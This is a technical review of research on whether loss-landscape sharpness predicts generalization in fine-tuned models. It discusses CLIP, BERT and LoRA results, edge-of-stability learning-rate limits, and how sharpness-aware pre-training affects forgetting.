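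The fine-tuning task, MNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The out-of-distribution test, HANS, contains sentence pairs that mislead models that rely on shortcuts. In the lexical-overlap part, the two sentences use the same words, but the second doesn't follow from the first. For example, "the judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer thanked the judge". In the subsequence part, the second sentence appears word for word within the first, and in the constituent part it is also a complete grammatical unit of the first.

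| Sharpness | Logit normalization | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case, ρ = 0.0005 | Yes | 0.04 | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.21 |
| Worst-case, ρ = 0.0005 | No | 0.04 | −0.24 | −0.22 | −0.07 |
| Average-case, ρ = 0.2 | Yes | −0.37 | −0.48 | −0.28 | 0.24 |
| Average-case, ρ = 0.2 | No | −0.34 | −0.58 | −0.39 | 0.16 |
| Average-case, ρ = 0.4 | Yes | 0.01 | −0.29 | −0.27 | 0.05 |
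| Average-case, ρ = 0.4 | No | 0.04 | −0.16 | −0.09 | 0.05 |

Worst-case sharpness had almost no correlation with MNLI error, with tau between −0.11 and 0.05 at every radius. All 50 models had very similar MNLI error, so there was little variation to predict. Error on the lexical-overlap part of HANS varied much more, from about 45% to 95%, but worst-case sharpness still had only a weak negative correlation with it.

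Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that sharpness is not useful for telling these models apart. That conclusion is fair for the worst-case measure they emphasized, but the average-case results are harder to dismiss. A tau of −0.58 among 50 models is far stronger than chance would produce, even allowing for the number of combinations they tried. Normalizing the logits reduces the correlation only to −0.48, so differences in confidence don't explain most of the correlation.

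This result matters because differences in fine-tuning settings can't explain it. Something else about a run, such as how far training had progressed when it stopped, could still affect both sharpness and error. Sharper BERT models also don't do better under distribution shift in general, because the same measures correlated weakly and positively with error on the constituent part.

### Would a different measure do better?

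In the CLIP and BERT groups, the strongest negative correlations came from average-case sharpness at small or medium radii, and they mostly weakened at the largest radius. For CLIP on ImageNet-A without logit normalization, tau went from −0.67 to −0.50 to −0.21 as the radius grew. All four positive correlations on CLIP's shifted test sets came from average-case sharpness at the largest radius. Neither the ImageNet-21k group nor worst-case sharpness followed this pattern.

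In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that the radius matters. They paired four measures of adaptive sharpness with four measures of a network's complexity. They then looked at pairs of models in which one was both flatter and simpler than the other, and counted how often that model had the larger generalization gap. A combination with no predictive value would be wrong about half the time.

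For an image transformer on CIFAR-100, curvature at the trained weights combined with a measure of the size of the network's logits was wrong in 40.6% of such pairs. Replacing that curvature with the average rise in loss under large perturbations, typically about half the size of each weight, reduced the error rate to 9.4%. For a convolutional network without batch normalization, with complexity measured by the length of the weight vector, the same replacement reduced it from 61.0% to 3.0%. In most of the comparisons, the size of the perturbations mattered far more than whether curvature was measured by the trace or the largest eigenvalue.

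Fine-tuned models may not show the same improvement. Cheng and colleagues mainly compare CIFAR classifiers and define the gap as test loss minus training loss, so a measure of logit size may predict it partly by detecting overconfidence. The largest average-case radius in the BERT group was 0.4, close to their 0.5, and at that radius tau on MNLI rose only to about zero. A larger radius may therefore remove a misleading negative correlation without producing a useful positive one.

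Another possible problem is that all three groups consist of transformers, and adaptive sharpness doesn't correct for every transformer symmetry. This probably matters most for the ImageNet-21k group, because the models within each of the other two groups were fine-tuned from the same weights and have had less opportunity to drift towards different arrangements of weights that compute the same function.

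### One checkpoint and many checkpoints

The ImageNet-21k group mixes many starting points, while the CLIP and BERT groups each have one. Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, tested whether this difference affects the correlation. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in two phases. They first held the learning rate constant until training settled into a steady pattern. They then continued training from each resulting checkpoint several times, at different learning rates that were all low enough for the network to converge.

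The paper calls the first phase "pre-training" and the second "fine-tuning", but both use the same images and labels. By the usual definition, each run is training from scratch with one change of learning rate. The experiment can therefore show how a shared starting point affects the correlation between sharpness and generalization, but not how changing the data between phases affects it.

Their measure of sharpness is the length of each batch's gradient, averaged over batches. At a very small radius, this is proportional to worst-case m-sharpness, with m equal to the batch size. It measures slope instead of curvature, and gradients usually shrink as the loss falls, so a network could look flatter only because it had trained further.

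To prevent this, Sadrtdinov and colleagues compared all the networks at a training loss of 0.0006. Training rarely stops at exactly that value, so they took the checkpoints just before and just after the loss crossed it, and computed a weighted average of the two sharpness values and another of the two test errors. Suppose the loss was 0.0008 at one checkpoint and 0.0004 at the next, with test errors of 5.0% and 4.8%. The target lies halfway between the two losses, so the network's test error counts as 4.9%. They also kept the overall length of the weights fixed, which removes one way scale can distort sharpness.

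Among runs from the same checkpoint, sharper solutions tended to have higher test error, as the flat-minima hypothesis predicts. Comparing runs from different checkpoints could weaken or reverse this pattern. In one case, solutions from two checkpoints had similar test error, but those from one were almost twice as sharp on average. All the runs plotted together still showed a broadly positive trend. Sadrtdinov and colleagues nevertheless conclude that sharpness and generalization are not directly correlated across checkpoints.

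Sharpness predicted generalization among models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint but not between checkpoints, much as it predicted test error among ResNets trained from scratch only within groups that shared a training recipe. The evidence for fine-tuned models is a scatter plot for one network on one dataset, without a value of tau, so it is hard to judge how strong the relationship is. Sharpness also had less variation to predict within some checkpoints. After the best first-phase learning rates, every second-phase rate gave about the same test accuracy, while after higher first-phase rates the solutions differed.

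In-distribution correlations in the CLIP and BERT groups are weak at best and sometimes negative, so a shared starting point isn't enough to produce a positive correlation. These results may differ partly from those of Sadrtdinov and colleagues because of how the runs were set up. Sadrtdinov and colleagues varied only the learning rate within each checkpoint and equalized the training loss, while the CLIP runs varied in five ways and did not have equalized training losses.

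### Sharpness in single layers of CLIP

A number for the whole network might hide differences between its layers. Abdollahpoorrostam (2024), in *In Search of the Successful Interpolation*, measured sharpness layer by layer to explain why a popular way of making fine-tuned CLIP models more robust sometimes fails. The method mixes the weights of the original and fine-tuned models:

w(α) = (1 − α) w_original + α w_fine-tuned

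The mixture is the original model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet often makes it less accurate on shifted data, but a mixture with α between 0 and 1 can be more accurate on that data than either model.

Abdollahpoorrostam tried this with nine CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested the mixtures on ImageNet-A. For some models, accuracy rose well above the original's before falling again, but for others no mixture beat the original. Average-case adaptive sharpness over the whole network did not predict accuracy, and flatter models again tended to do worse on the shifted data.

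The layer-wise results cover four of the nine models, two successes and two failures. To find which layers reduce accuracy, Abdollahpoorrostam mixed one layer at a time and kept the others at their original weights. He calls the layers that reduced accuracy on their own straggler layers. In both failing models, at least one layer had nearly zero sharpness. In the successful models, a layer with nearly zero sharpness appeared at the mixture with the highest accuracy, just before accuracy began to fall.

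So here an extremely *flat* layer is the warning sign. In a test on two failing models, Abdollahpoorrostam set a random half of the weights in the straggler layers to zero before mixing, and accuracy no longer collapsed. This is evidence that those layers were responsible, but not that their flatness was the problem, because zeroing half of a layer's weights also weakens everything else that fine-tuning did to it.

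The measurement uses the loss on ImageNet-A, not on the training data, so it is not sharpness in the usual sense. Computing it requires labelled test images, and anyone who has those could measure accuracy on them directly. The procedure also perturbs a layer of the fine-tuned model and then mixes the result with the original model, so the perturbation shrinks in proportion to α. For the failing models, the best point on the path is α = 0, where the perturbation has no effect and sharpness would therefore be zero for every layer. Four models are also too few to establish a correlation.

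*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) draws a nearly opposite lesson about layers. It fine-tunes CLIP through low-rank adapters and concentrates smoothing on the sharpest layers, on the assumption that these threaten robustness most. The approach above instead treats very flat layers as a sign of failure. The two approaches measure sharpness on different data, so both could be right.

### Language models and low-rank adapters

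Few studies from 2025 and 2026 report correlations between sharpness and test error across many fine-tuned language models, although these models matter most to current practice. Deng and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had "barely" discussed this correlation for low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

Like the other results showing that SAM improves fine-tuning, their main results compare the accuracy of training methods rather than the sharpness of models. For example, when they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on small samples from six language tasks, average accuracy was 80.0% with ordinary LoRA, 81.3% with SAM added, and 83.1% with the more computationally demanding version of their own method.

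Their results for different radii also don't point to a simple relationship. They fine-tuned a vision-language model with four perturbation radii on two question-answering datasets:

| Radius ρ | ScienceQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 90.1% | 50.7% |
| 0.05 | 90.0% | 51.7% |
| 0.1 | 90.0% | 50.6% |
| 0.2 | 91.6% | 51.0% |
| 0.6 | 89.6% | 50.0% |

The best radius was 0.2 on one dataset and 0.05 on the other, and the largest radius did worse than ordinary LoRA on both. If larger radii gave flatter solutions here, as they generally do in image classifiers trained with SAM, the flattest models were the least accurate.

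Other recent papers compute curvature for adapters to study different questions. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) estimates the largest Hessian eigenvalue for the language model Qwen3 with several LoRA variants that initialize the adapter differently. Every variant started with higher curvature than ordinary LoRA. These values describe the adapters before training, so they are more relevant to which learning rates will be stable than to how well the final models generalize.

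*First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) examines the loss around only one adapter, trained for 300 steps on a mixture of five language tasks, so it can't show whether sharper adapters generalize worse. It also measures curvature directly in the adapter's two matrices, where the rescaling problem applies. A comparison across many adapters would need to correct for rescaling, and its result could depend on whether it perturbs only the adapter or the full weights.

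Ju and colleagues found that their measure tracked the generalization gap among fine-tuned models, including versions of BERT, but the measure combines curvature with how far the weights moved during fine-tuning.

*From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports a result that favours the flat-minima hypothesis. Sharper detectors of synthetic speech generally had higher error on several test sets, though the strength of the correlation varied considerably from one set to another. The detectors trained with SAM were generally flatter than those trained without it, so some of the correlation may reflect SAM's benefits rather than a relationship that would hold among detectors trained in the ordinary way.

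## Why can the sign of the correlation change?

The leading explanation is that sharpness mostly reflects the learning rate. Higher learning rates tend to produce flatter networks and can raise or lower test error depending on the setting. Sharpness could therefore correlate with test error in either direction without affecting it. Andriushchenko and colleagues proposed this explanation after finding correlations of both signs. It accounts for much of the pattern but not for every negative correlation, and it does not establish whether the training regime itself matters.

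### The stability limit

Gradient descent can't settle at a minimum that is too sharp for its learning rate. Suppose the loss depends on a single weight w and equals ½a(w − w*)², where w* is the minimum and a is the curvature. The slope is a(w − w*), so each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by

1 − ηa

With a curvature of 20 and a learning rate of 0.09, this factor is −0.8. The weight jumps to the other side of the minimum at every step but lands closer each time, and after ten steps only 11% of the original distance remains. With a learning rate of 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and after ten steps the distance has grown sixfold. The distance grows when the factor is below −1, which happens when the curvature exceeds 2/η. In a network with many weights, the same rule applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so steps become unstable once the largest eigenvalue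 exceeds 2/η.

This rule only sets an upper limit on the largest eigenvalue, but Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that the eigenvalue usually reaches that limit. When they trained with full batches, it tended to keep increasing as long as it was below 2/η, which they call progressive sharpening. With extremely small steps, it rose from about 6 to about 2,228 in one CIFAR-10 classifier. With ordinary learning rates, it rose to 2/η and then hovered at or just above that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling in the long run, although the one-weight example would suggest that training should break down.

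One of their experiments is good evidence that the learning rate limits sharpness. They trained a network with η = 0.01 until its largest eigenvalue levelled off near 200, then cut the learning rate to about 0.0067. The eigenvalue immediately began to rise again and stopped near 300, the new value of 2/η. Keeping the eigenvalue below 2/η throughout training is possible but very slow. The CIFAR-10 classifier would have needed at least 16,622 steps this way, but it finished in 329 with a learning rate of 0.16.

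The value 2/η applies to plain gradient descent with full batches. Standard momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, raises the limit to (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η for the common choice β = 0.9. With small random batches, sharpness doesn't always settle at a fixed value, although higher learning rates and smaller batches still lower it. With cross-entropy loss, the largest eigenvalue typically drops near the end of training as the classifier's predictions become more confident. Cohen and colleagues don't claim that this eigenvalue affects generalization.

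A network has to reach the limit before the learning rate can control its sharpness in this way. Cohen and colleagues found less sharpening in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. In *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024), final sharpness did not depend on the learning rate when the initial weights were small. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), sharpness rises during training only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilize. A pre-trained model that is already sharp may therefore not sharpen further, particularly if fine-tuning is short and uses a low learning rate. Its final sharpness would then reflect its pre-training more than its fine-tuning.

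The limit applies to the largest Hessian eigenvalue, but the comparisons among transformers mostly used adaptive sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore checked whether adaptive sharpness also varies with the learning rate. ResNets and transformers trained on CIFAR-10 with higher learning rates tended to have lower adaptive sharpness, most clearly among networks with the same augmentation. They found the same relationship in fine-tuned CLIP models, with and without logit normalization. They also point out that batch size, momentum and weight decay affect the noise in SGD much as the learning rate does. The results of a study that varies all four may therefore show the same trend several times.

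### Large learning rates with random and pre-trained starts

In training from scratch, a fairly high learning rate often finds better solutions than a low one. Sadrtdinov and colleagues divided learning rates into three ranges. At the lowest rates the network converges, at intermediate rates its loss fluctuates around a level above zero, and at the highest rates its predictions are no better than chance. The best results came from starting at a rate just above those that allow convergence and lowering it later. Networks trained this way were more accurate than any trained at a constant low rate.

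Sadrtdinov and colleagues traced the benefit to the features the networks learned. In an artificial task, each input had 16 features, any one of which was enough to classify it. They tested the networks on inputs in which only one feature was informative. Networks trained with low learning rates had learned a little about every feature but none reliably, while those trained just above the convergence threshold relied heavily on a few. On CIFAR-10, networks trained just above the threshold relied most on details of intermediate size, which earlier research had linked to good generalization. Networks trained with still higher rates lacked this focus and were less accurate, so the benefit has a limit even in training from scratch.

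A pre-trained network already has useful features, and a high learning rate can overwrite them. Andriushchenko and colleagues explain their CLIP results this way. CLIP's original features come from a far larger dataset than ImageNet and are more robust to shifted data. Models fine-tuned at higher learning rates tended to have higher error on the shifted test sets.

More direct evidence comes from language models. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights each to follow instructions, using a range of learning rates. At the same training loss on the new data, models fine-tuned at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal features had moved further from those of the original models.

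The reason seems to be that, as Rofin and colleagues found, the change in features per step grew roughly in proportion to the learning rate, while the fall in loss grew more slowly. Suppose doubling the learning rate doubles the feature change per step but makes the loss fall only 1.5 times as fast. Reaching a given loss then takes two-thirds as many steps, and the features change by a third more in total.

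These tests measured skills unrelated to the fine-tuning data, unlike the shifted versions of ImageNet used for CLIP. Rofin and colleagues did not report test performance on the fine-tuning task. But their toy model, a diagonal linear network, suggests why damage may appear only out of distribution. Training from small random weights recovered the features the new task needed. Training from pre-trained weights with a high learning rate erased many old features that the new task didn't use, which hurts performance only on tests that need them. A low learning rate preserved more of these features.

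However, high learning rates don't always hurt performance on shifted data. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) found that, across a range of datasets, models and optimizers, high learning rates made networks rely less on features that predict the label only by coincidence in the training data. The harm in fine-tuning therefore probably comes from losing good pre-trained features, rather than from high learning rates being generally harmful under distribution shift.

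### One learning rate, two signs

The invented example below shows how these effects could reverse the correlation. In it, sharpness is exactly 2/η, and each row uses the same learning rate for both regimes for simplicity.

| Learning rate | Sharpness | Test error from scratch | Fine-tuned, in-distribution error | Fine-tuned, out-of-distribution error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 50 | 10% | 24% | 30% |
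| 0.05 | 40 | 9% | 22% | 32% |
| 0.067 | 30 | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 7% | 21% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Kendall's tau with sharpness | | +1 | +0.2 | −1 |

Five models make ten pairs. Among the models trained from scratch, the sharper model in every pair has the higher error, so tau is +1. Among the fine-tuned models, the sharper model in every pair has the lower out-of-distribution error, so tau is −1. The fine-tuned models' in-distribution error is lowest at an intermediate learning rate, and the sharper model has the higher error in only six of the ten pairs, as the flat-minima hypothesis predicts. This gives a tau of 0.2, about as weak as the correlations for CLIP on ImageNet.

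Sharpness needn't have any effect on error in this example, because the learning rate can produce both correlations. Someone who compared sharpness only with the errors of the models trained from scratch might still conclude that flatness improves generalization, or that it harms generalization if they used only the out-of-distribution errors.

### Flatter but farther away

The learning rate also changes how large the weights become. Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026), in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with full batches, mostly small ones on 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. Within each comparison, the networks started from the same small weights and trained to the same loss, so only the learning rate differed. The results changed abruptly at a critical learning rate of about

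η_c = 2/s

where s is the highest sharpness the network reaches when it trains with infinitely small steps. Below this rate, final sharpness and the norm (overall size) of the weights were nearly constant. Above it, sharpness fell in line with 2/η, while the norm generally rose. If s is 400, for example, the critical rate is 0.005. Raising the rate from 0.001 to 0.004 then changes almost nothing, but raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 halves sharpness from 200 to 100. A study that used only rates below 0.005 would have hardly any differences in sharpness to compare with test error.

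In these experiments, the smallest weights never gave the best generalization, and the lowest sharpness didn't always give it. On MNIST with a squared-error loss, test loss followed a clear U-shaped curve as the learning rate increased. The pattern was weaker on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and absent on CIFAR-10 with squared error. Where the curve is U-shaped, sharper networks have higher test loss at learning rates below the best one and lower test loss at rates above it. So even for one network trained from scratch on one dataset, the sign of the correlation can change with the range of learning rates that researchers try.

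Matveev and colleagues also used a small model to show why neither extreme is necessarily best. The model predicts w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂ and trains on a single example. Suppose the inputs are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the correct output is 3, and the true relationship is x₁ + x₂. All the solutions below fit this example perfectly.

| Solution | w₁² | w₂² | Sum of squared weights | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
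| Smallest weights | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24 |
| True relationship | 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Flattest | 3 | 0 | 3 | 12 |

The true relationship lies between the extremes on both measures. A learning rate of 0.1 rules out solutions sharper than 20, which excludes the solution with the smallest weights but still allows the true relationship. A much higher learning rate would exclude the true relationship too.

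When training starts from small random weights, the norm is roughly the distance the weights have moved. The natural counterpart in fine-tuning is the distance from the pre-trained weights. Matveev and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, but the feature changes that Rofin and colleagues measured suggest a similar trade-off, in which higher learning rates give flatter models that keep less of what they learned in pre-training.

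Such a trade-off could reverse the correlation even if flatness helps. Suppose a higher learning rate lowers sharpness from 50 to 10 but increases the distance the weights move from 1 to 2. If each unit of sharpness adds 0.1 percentage points to test error, the drop in sharpness reduces error by 4 points. The flatter model's overall error is then 3 points lower if each unit of distance adds 1 point, but 2 points higher if each unit adds 6. Moving farther probably does little harm when training starts from random weights, which contain nothing worth preserving, and more harm when it starts from pre-trained ones. A negative correlation among fine-tuned models is therefore weak evidence that flatness is useless or harmful.

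### Pooling different training recipes

The sign can also change when researchers combine groups of models. In this invented example, three learning rates produce three networks without augmentation and three with it:

| Group | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Without augmentation | 10, 20, 30 | 12%, 13%, 14% |
| With augmentation | 40, 50, 60 | 6%, 7%, 8% |

Within each group, the sharper network always has the higher error, so tau is +1. But the augmented networks are all sharper and more accurate than the others. Of the 15 pairs, 6 are within a group and agree with the flat-minima hypothesis, while 9 are between groups and disagree with it. The pooled tau is (6 − 9)/15, or −0.2.

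Adding groups can make the reversal stronger because a larger share of pairs falls between groups. With four large groups of equal size, about a quarter of pairs are within a group. If all the within-group pairs agreed with the hypothesis and all the between-group pairs disagreed, tau would be about 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. Andriushchenko and colleagues' ResNets formed four groups, so a pooled tau of −0.36 is compatible with a strong positive correlation in every group.

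Real networks can behave like those in the example. For VGG-19, an older convolutional network, Mason-Williams and colleagues found that higher learning rates typically gave flatter minima, but augmentation gave the best accuracy and sharper minima than the baseline. Raising the learning rate and adding augmentation can therefore both improve a network while changing its sharpness in opposite directions.

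The pooled correlation matters more for choosing between training recipes, because sharpness then has to predict generalization across groups. The within-group correlation is better for testing whether flatness helps, since it holds augmentation constant, but it may only reflect the learning rate, which still varies within each group.

### Is the training regime responsible?

Whether correlations are positive in training from scratch and negative in fine-tuning depends heavily on which results one compares. Transformers trained from scratch also show negative correlations, including for all 48 versions of sharpness tested on CIFAR-10. If the starting weights alone determined the sign, these correlations should have been positive.

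The clearest negative correlations for CLIP are out-of-distribution, while many of the positive results from scratch are in-distribution. The difference narrows when both are tested out-of-distribution. For worst-case adaptive sharpness without logit normalization, at the same radius, tau on four shifted versions of ImageNet ranged from −0.27 to −0.45 for transformers trained from scratch and from −0.18 to −0.58 for CLIP. With logit normalization, tau ranged from −0.07 to 0.09 from scratch and from −0.28 to −0.47 for CLIP, so the regimes still differ under that measure only. The two groups of models also differ in pre-training data, exact transformer design and which settings varied.

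Changing the sharpness measure can also reverse the sign for the same models, as normalizing the logits does for the ImageNet transformers trained from scratch. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argue in *Hide & Seek* that existing measures fail on transformers because they don't fully account for the symmetries in how transformers combine parts of their input. After correcting for these symmetries, they report a strong correlation between sharpness and generalization. Some of the weak correlations for transformers may therefore be due to how sharpness was measured. Most of the fine-tuned models studied so far are transformers, so researchers could easily mistake this measurement problem for an effect of fine-tuning.

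The correlations changed only slightly when Andriushchenko and colleagues used the generalization gap instead of test error. This choice could have affected the signs, because strong augmentation can raise training error and so reduce a model's gap without making it more accurate on new data.

The learning rate can't explain all of these results. The BERT models differed only in random seed, yet one sharpness measure gave a tau of −0.58 on an out-of-distribution test. The transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21k were fine-tuned with only two learning rates, each applied to the same set of pre-training recipes, so most of the variation among them must come from something else.

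Dropout may be part of the answer for these transformers. Among their counterparts trained only on ImageNet, worst-case sharpness with logit normalization mainly separated models trained with dropout and random layer-skipping from those trained without them, and this division did not match the models' test errors. Within each of the two clusters, models with more weight decay fairly consistently did better on shifted data, but sharpness did not capture this trend. A broader explanation therefore fits better, in which sharpness reflects whichever training settings affect it most, and its correlation with error depends on how those settings affect error. The learning rate is the best-documented of these settings.

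### The missing experiment

A study could isolate the effect of the starting weights by training one architecture on one target dataset from both random and pre-trained weights, with the same learning rates and both kinds of test. No published study seems to have done all of this, but two come close.

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2019) trained BERT-large on four language tasks from both random and pre-trained weights in *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT*. Fine-tuning led to wider minima and better generalization. This difference between regimes agrees with the flat-minima hypothesis, but it doesn't measure the correlation within each regime, because each task had only one learning rate. Hao and colleagues also judged flatness from plots. In their two-dimensional plots, one unit along the main axis is the distance the weights moved during training, so a model that moved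 less would look flatter even if its curvature were the same. They adjusted the scale in their one-dimensional plots, and the fine-tuned minima still looked flatter. The networks trained from scratch tended to end with a higher training loss, despite more epochs, so the two sets of minima weren't equally deep.

In *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning*, Mehta, Patil and colleagues (2021) measured sharpness numerically, with a metric like that of Keskar and colleagues. They trained networks on sequences of image or text tasks, again starting from either random or pre-trained weights. The pre-trained networks reached flatter minima, did better on each task and forgot less of the earlier ones. Mehta and colleagues did not vary the learning rate systematically or test for a correlation within each regime, and forgetting an earlier task differs from failing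 on shifted data.

It isn't clear that pre-training generally makes the final minimum flatter. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21k were sharper by worst-case adaptive sharpness than those trained only on ImageNet, although they generalized better. *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* (2021) conjectures that pre-training reduces gradient noise in the next stage of training, leading to narrower minima and worse generalization. These disagreements may come from differences in the sharpness measure, the data or the learning rate, which the missing experiment would hold constant or vary deliberately.

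A modest experiment could train models from random and pre-trained weights, using seven learning rates and five random seeds for each starting point, or 70 runs in all. If sharpness and generalization were unrelated, Kendall's tau across 35 independent models would fall outside ±0.23 about 5% of the time. Every run should use the same augmentation and train to the same loss, and the researchers should choose their sharpness measures in advance. They should also use a single pre-trained checkpoint, because Rofin and colleagues found that fine-tuning from a sharper checkpoint has much the same effect as raising the learning rate. The learning rates would have to span a wide range, because a rate that suits random weights may destroy pre-trained features.

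If the learning-rate explanation is right, sharpness should correlate positively with error where higher learning rates reduce error and negatively where they increase it. The sign could then differ between in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests of the same fine-tuned models. The starting weights would affect the correlation indirectly, by changing how a high learning rate affects error. If they affect it in some other way, the correlations for models trained from scratch and fine-tuned models should differ even when higher learning rates have the same effect on error in both.

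Learning rate and sharpness would still vary together in this design, so it couldn't show whether flatness itself helps. Testing that would also require changing sharpness at a fixed learning rate, for example with several SAM radii, and checking whether test error changes with it. SAM also affects features and gradient noise, so even a clear result would need to be confirmed with a second way of changing sharpness.

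## Do flatter pre-trained weights make fine-tuning go better?

Language models that start fine-tuning from flatter weights usually forget less of what they learned in pre-training, and controlled experiments from 2026 suggest that flatness is part of the reason. There is weaker evidence that flatter starting weights also help a model learn the new task.

Forgetting depends on the sharpness of the pre-training loss at the weights where fine-tuning starts. Whether sharpness predicts generalization among fine-tuned models is a separate question, and the correlations that address it used the sharpness of the fine-tuning loss at the weights where fine-tuning ended. A model can be flat by one measure and sharp by the other, because the two losses are computed on different data.

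### Why a sharp start should increase forgetting

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, measure forgetting as the rise in pre-training loss that fine-tuning causes. Let Δ be the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights and κ the curvature of the pre-training loss in the direction of Δ. The Taylor expansion for small perturbations applies here too, with Δ as the perturbation. Long pre-training usually leaves the gradient small, so the curvature term should dominate, which gives

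forgetting ≈ ½ κ‖Δ‖²

With a curvature of 20 and a distance of 0.1, the loss rises by 0.1. Halving the curvature reduces the rise to 0.05, while halving the distance instead reduces it to 0.025.

Here, the only curvature that matters is that of the pre-training loss along the update. The bound that Ju and colleagues derived for fine-tuned models also considers curvature only along the update, but it uses the fine-tuning loss.

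This argument needs fewer assumptions than the classic picture of a shifted test loss, because fine-tuning actually moves the weights and the loss that rises is the one whose curvature was measured. But the formula may fail if fine-tuning moves the weights too far for a quadratic approximation. Developers also don't know during pre-training which direction fine-tuning will move the weights, so they can only lower curvature in general and hope that this lowers it in that direction.

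Rescaling also complicates the comparison. In the two-weight example, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give an output of 1. Suppose the fine-tuning target is 1.1 and we take one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01. The flat copy's output moves to about 1.002, and the sharp copy's to about 1.1. The sharp copy has both learned and forgotten much more. Once both copies output 1.1, they have forgotten the same amount. A fair test should therefore compare models at the same fine-tuning loss, not after the same number of steps.

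### Flattening the weights during pre-training

Watts and colleagues made this comparison with small language models of 20 to 150 million weights. They did more than 80 pre-training runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs, using datasets of computer code, mathematics, instructions and music. For each pre-trained model, they tried many fine-tuning learning rates and recorded both losses so they could compare forgetting at equal fine-tuning loss.

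Pre-training with SAM reduced forgetting on all five datasets. The largest reduction Watts and colleagues highlight was for a model with 60 million weights, pre-trained on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned on code. Fine-tuning raised its pre-training loss by about 0.5 if it had been pre-trained with AdamW and by about 0.1 if it had been pre-trained with SAM. SAM helped least on the instruction data, and they suspect this is because that dataset is closer to the pre-training text.

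Watts and colleagues found that models pre-trained with SAM forgot less than other models with the same pre-training loss. They matched the loss to check whether SAM works like stopping pre-training early. This was possible because SAM often gave a slightly worse model before fine-tuning, and models pre-trained for longer can forget more.

Raising the peak learning rate in pre-training also consistently reduced forgetting, even when it made the pre-trained model worse. Shortening the final phase of pre-training, when the learning rate decays, had the same effect. The pre-trained model was best when this phase took up 20% of training, but forgetting was lowest at 5%, the shortest length tested. Applying SAM only during this phase gave much of the benefit of using it throughout, and added about 10% to the computation instead of about 100%.

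In a test of this explanation on the 60-million-weight models, both SAM and higher peak learning rates lowered curvature along the fine-tuning direction. However, the quadratic formula usually overestimated forgetting, and its errors grew with the amount of pre-training, so it was least accurate for the heavily pre-trained models, where SAM helped most. The formula works better as a rough upper limit than as a forecast, so lower curvature may explain only part of the improvement.

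More direct evidence comes from perturbing the weights without fine-tuning. When Watts and colleagues added random noise to the weights or rounded them to 4 bits each, the loss rose less in models pre-trained with SAM. After pre-training on 24 billion tokens, rounding raised the loss by 0.14 with AdamW and by 0.08 with SAM. This is close to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's idea that weights at a flat minimum need fewer digits.

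The largest experiment used OLMo-2-1B, a public language model with about a billion weights that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. Watts and colleagues trained it on another 50 billion, using either SAM or the standard recipe. The SAM version scored slightly lower on a set of ten benchmarks (42.9 against 43.2). After fine-tuning on two mathematics datasets, its benchmark score fell 31% and 22% less than the standard version's, and after fine-tuning on instructions it fell 35% less. It did not fall less after fine-tuning on music.

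SAM also reduced the damage from 4-bit rounding by 40%, but this figure depends heavily on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. After rounding, the SAM model scored 35.2 on GSM8K and the standard model scored 21.6, a difference that accounts for about four-fifths of SAM's advantage. On the other nine benchmarks, SAM reduced the damage by only about 17%, measured from the standard model's original scores.

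### Leaving out the learning-rate decay

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training because this reduces the loss. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, either keeping the learning rate constant after a short warm-up or lowering it according to one of several common schedules. They then fine-tuned each model on instruction data, trying many learning rates and choosing the best for that model.

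Some models also went through mid-training, a shorter stage on more carefully selected data between pre-training and fine-tuning. The table compares the scores of models that kept a constant learning rate throughout with the best score from any decaying schedule. Scores are average benchmark results in points.

| Model | Training before fine-tuning | Loss before fine-tuning | Score before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning |
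|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Pre-training | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion | Pre-training | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion | Pre-training and mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion | Pre-training and mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion | Longer pre-training (2 trillion tokens) | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
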